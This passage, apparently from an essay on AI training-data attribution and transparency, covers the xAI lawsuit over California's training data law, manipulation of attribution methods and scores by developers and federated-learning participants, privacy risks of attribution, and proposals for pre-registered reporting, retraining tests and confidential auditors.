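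xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's AI training data law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI had claimed the state was taking its property, and that the court found this claim too abstract. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that the ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

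xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a background page on the case from July 2026, says that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply and that a decision was due later in the year. The Knight Institute filed a brief supporting greater transparency, which it describes in its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The outcome could affect more than this one law, because a rule that makes companies publish information raises questions of free speech. Lawfare notes that the appeal may shape how strictly courts examine other AI transparency laws.

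### Why a summary can't replace the data

Suppose two developers scrape the same household-tips website. One of its 10,000 pages is the comic story about cleaning a bath with bleach and ammonia, and only one developer's filter removes it. Both developers publish identical summaries, in which they list the website and tick the same range for the amount of text.

The story had no direct effect on the first model and may have had a large one on the second. The summaries don't show this difference, so any method that uses only the summaries must give the same answer for both models and be wrong about at least one of them.

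If the developers had bought the story in a vendor's private collection, the EU summary might not even name the collection. The website's owner would still learn from the summaries that both companies had scraped the site, which could be enough to start asking questions or bring a claim.

### Choosing the convenient answer

Even with access, a result may not be trustworthy, because different types of attribution method mostly disagree about the same output. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had given the opposite result.

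This doesn't take many attempts. If each of five methods had an independent 20% chance of missing the vendor's collection, a company that tried all five would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that missed it. In practice, similar methods tend to fail together, so the true chance would be lower. But the company can also vary the wording of the query, the part of the answer it scores, the part of the training set it searches and whether it reports pages or whole websites. An accuser with the same access could keep trying until some method attributed the answer to the collection.

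This can happen without outright dishonesty. An engineer who gets a strange-looking list may assume that a setting is wrong, change it and stop when the list looks reasonable. The published result would then reflect the engineer's expectations as much as the model.

### Participants who inflate their own scores

Those who supply the data may also try to influence the result. In distributed training, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals, for example, might protect patients' records by each training a copy of the model on their own data and sending back only the changes to the model. Attribution scores can then determine how much each hospital is paid.

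Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, showed that one participant can raise its own attribution score without supplying any more real data. In tests with ten participants, the one that started in last place rose to between second and seventh in all nine combinations of three image datasets and three network designs. Honest participants' scores also changed. In the three combinations where they tested a standard filter for suspicious contributions, it caught the cheating participant in at most 2% of training rounds. Picking a participant at random would catch it in 10%.

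Gao and colleagues say that the model's accuracy stayed within a narrow range, which is a little generous, since it fell by 4.4 percentage points in one combination and rose by 7.1 in another. But in most combinations, the change in accuracy wouldn't have revealed the cheating. Where accuracy rose, the participant arguably earned some of its higher score, because these scores measure how useful a contribution is to the model. But a hospital consortium that wants to pay for real patients' data would still be paying for something else.

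Participants who had contributed little gained the most from cheating, while those near the top gained almost nothing. This is bad for a payment scheme because the people it should pay least have the most reason to cheat. The experiments used image classifiers and scores for whole participants, so they don't show that an author could inflate a web page's influence on a chatbot. Still, anyone who ties money to a score should expect people to try to inflate it.

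### What the examples can reveal

Attribution is meant to reveal training data, which is a problem when the data is private. If a developer trained a model on users' conversations, tracing its answer about a rare illness might bring up a patient's chat as an influential example. Removing the patient's name may not help much if the chat also mentions their town, job and date of diagnosis.

Showing only the source is safer, but even the name of a small clinic's patient forum can reveal a lot. A score alone can too. Someone could enter a guess about a neighbour as a query and check whether any training document gets an unusually high score. This is a form of membership inference, and a public attribution service would make it easier.

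The cases where attribution works best can be the hardest to publish. If a model recites someone's home address because it memorised one document, that document explains the output well, but a public tool should not display it. The developer has to withhold it, and outsiders then can't tell whether the developer is protecting someone's privacy or withholding the result for its own convenience.

### Rules for reporting

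A developer could guard against selective reporting by fixing the method in advance. Before seeing any results, it would publish the model version, the data to search, the attribution method and its settings, the unit of attribution and the number of results to report. Someone else should then choose the queries, because the developer could otherwise test many settings privately and publish the ones that gave the results it preferred. Together, these steps would show that the developer didn't pick its answer from several alternatives, but not that the method is accurate.

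Reporting several methods together makes it harder to hide an inconvenient result. Agreement between a gradient method and a search for shared words is more informative than agreement between two gradient methods, which may share faults. But when the methods disagree, reporting them all doesn't show which one is right.

The result depends heavily on the rule for combining the methods. Suppose each of the five methods has an independent 80% chance of finding the vendor's collection when it is responsible. If all five have to find it, the collection is identified only 33% of the time. If one is enough, it is identified nearly always, but so are many collections that were not responsible. A company would prefer the first rule and an injured customer the second, so they need to agree on one before anyone runs the analysis.

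A retraining test goes further because it checks the prediction instead of comparing estimates. A regulator could ask the company to fine-tune the model again without the collection, using the repeated runs and random removals needed for a fair comparison. A positive result would show that the collection made a difference in that training process, but a negative result wouldn't rule out its influence if other data had the same effect.

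A retraining test is often affordable for fine-tuning but not for the pretraining of a frontier model, where the parties would have to use a smaller stand-in. The results for stand-ins suggest choosing one with the same architecture, but those tests involved small models and rather weak predictions. A retraining test on a stand-in provides evidence about the kind of data involved, but only indirect evidence about the model that gave the advice.

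### An auditor with confidential access

A trusted auditor could examine the data without publishing it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that governments could give qualified auditors the right to run attribution queries, so that they wouldn't have to read the whole dataset. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes a broader duty for developers above a certain size, who would disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets, and how they filtered them, to a government or third-party auditor through a secure platform.

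Hausenloy and colleagues focus mainly on dangerous capabilities, but their proposal would also supply what attribution lacks. They acknowledge that governments would need more technical expertise. They also explain that data is hard to supervise because people can copy it, hide it on ordinary drives or generate new data in secret. An auditor's copy would be one more target for thieves, who could use the data to build a similar model.

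The auditor would first need to know whether the data it received is the data the model was trained on. A company under investigation could delete the 300 pages that recommend the mixture and hand over the rest, and attribution on what remained might look normal. Hausenloy and colleagues mention *proof of training data*, an emerging set of techniques for verifying which data a developer used to train a model. Without something like it, the auditor can only draw conclusions from the files the company provided.

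They also propose *canary tokens*, unique strings that authors put in sensitive documents. A regulator would tell developers about the strings, and they would have to scan their data and remove any document that contains one. An auditor could use the same strings to check whether a document is still in the data, without calculating influence. But a canary can show only that a document is present, not what the model learned from it.

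For outsiders to rely on such an audit, at least these conditions would have to hold:

- The auditor can check that the weights, data and training records belong to the model the public uses, ideally because the developer committed to a digital fingerprint of each at the time.
- The auditor chooses the queries and can search every stage of training, including private data.
- The auditor can test the method on planted examples in a fine-tuned copy of the model.
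- The auditor can order retraining tests and watch them run.
- The public report includes failed and contradictory results, and says how much material the auditor withheld and why.
- The developer can't dismiss the auditor or veto the report.

An audit like this could show that an independent person with the right material had checked a particular claim, and whether the claim passed. The public would still have to trust the auditor, since nobody else could repeat the work.

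With an open model like OLMo, by contrast, anyone can repeat an attribution, try a rival method and publish any disagreement. Researchers can use open models to test which methods work, how often they fail and how easy they are to manipulate. As a reasonable minimum, a regulator could require a method to pass such tests before accepting it for a closed model. But the methods may behave differently on a larger model with a different architecture, and success on OLMo can't show which documents led another company's chatbot to recommend bleach and ammonia.
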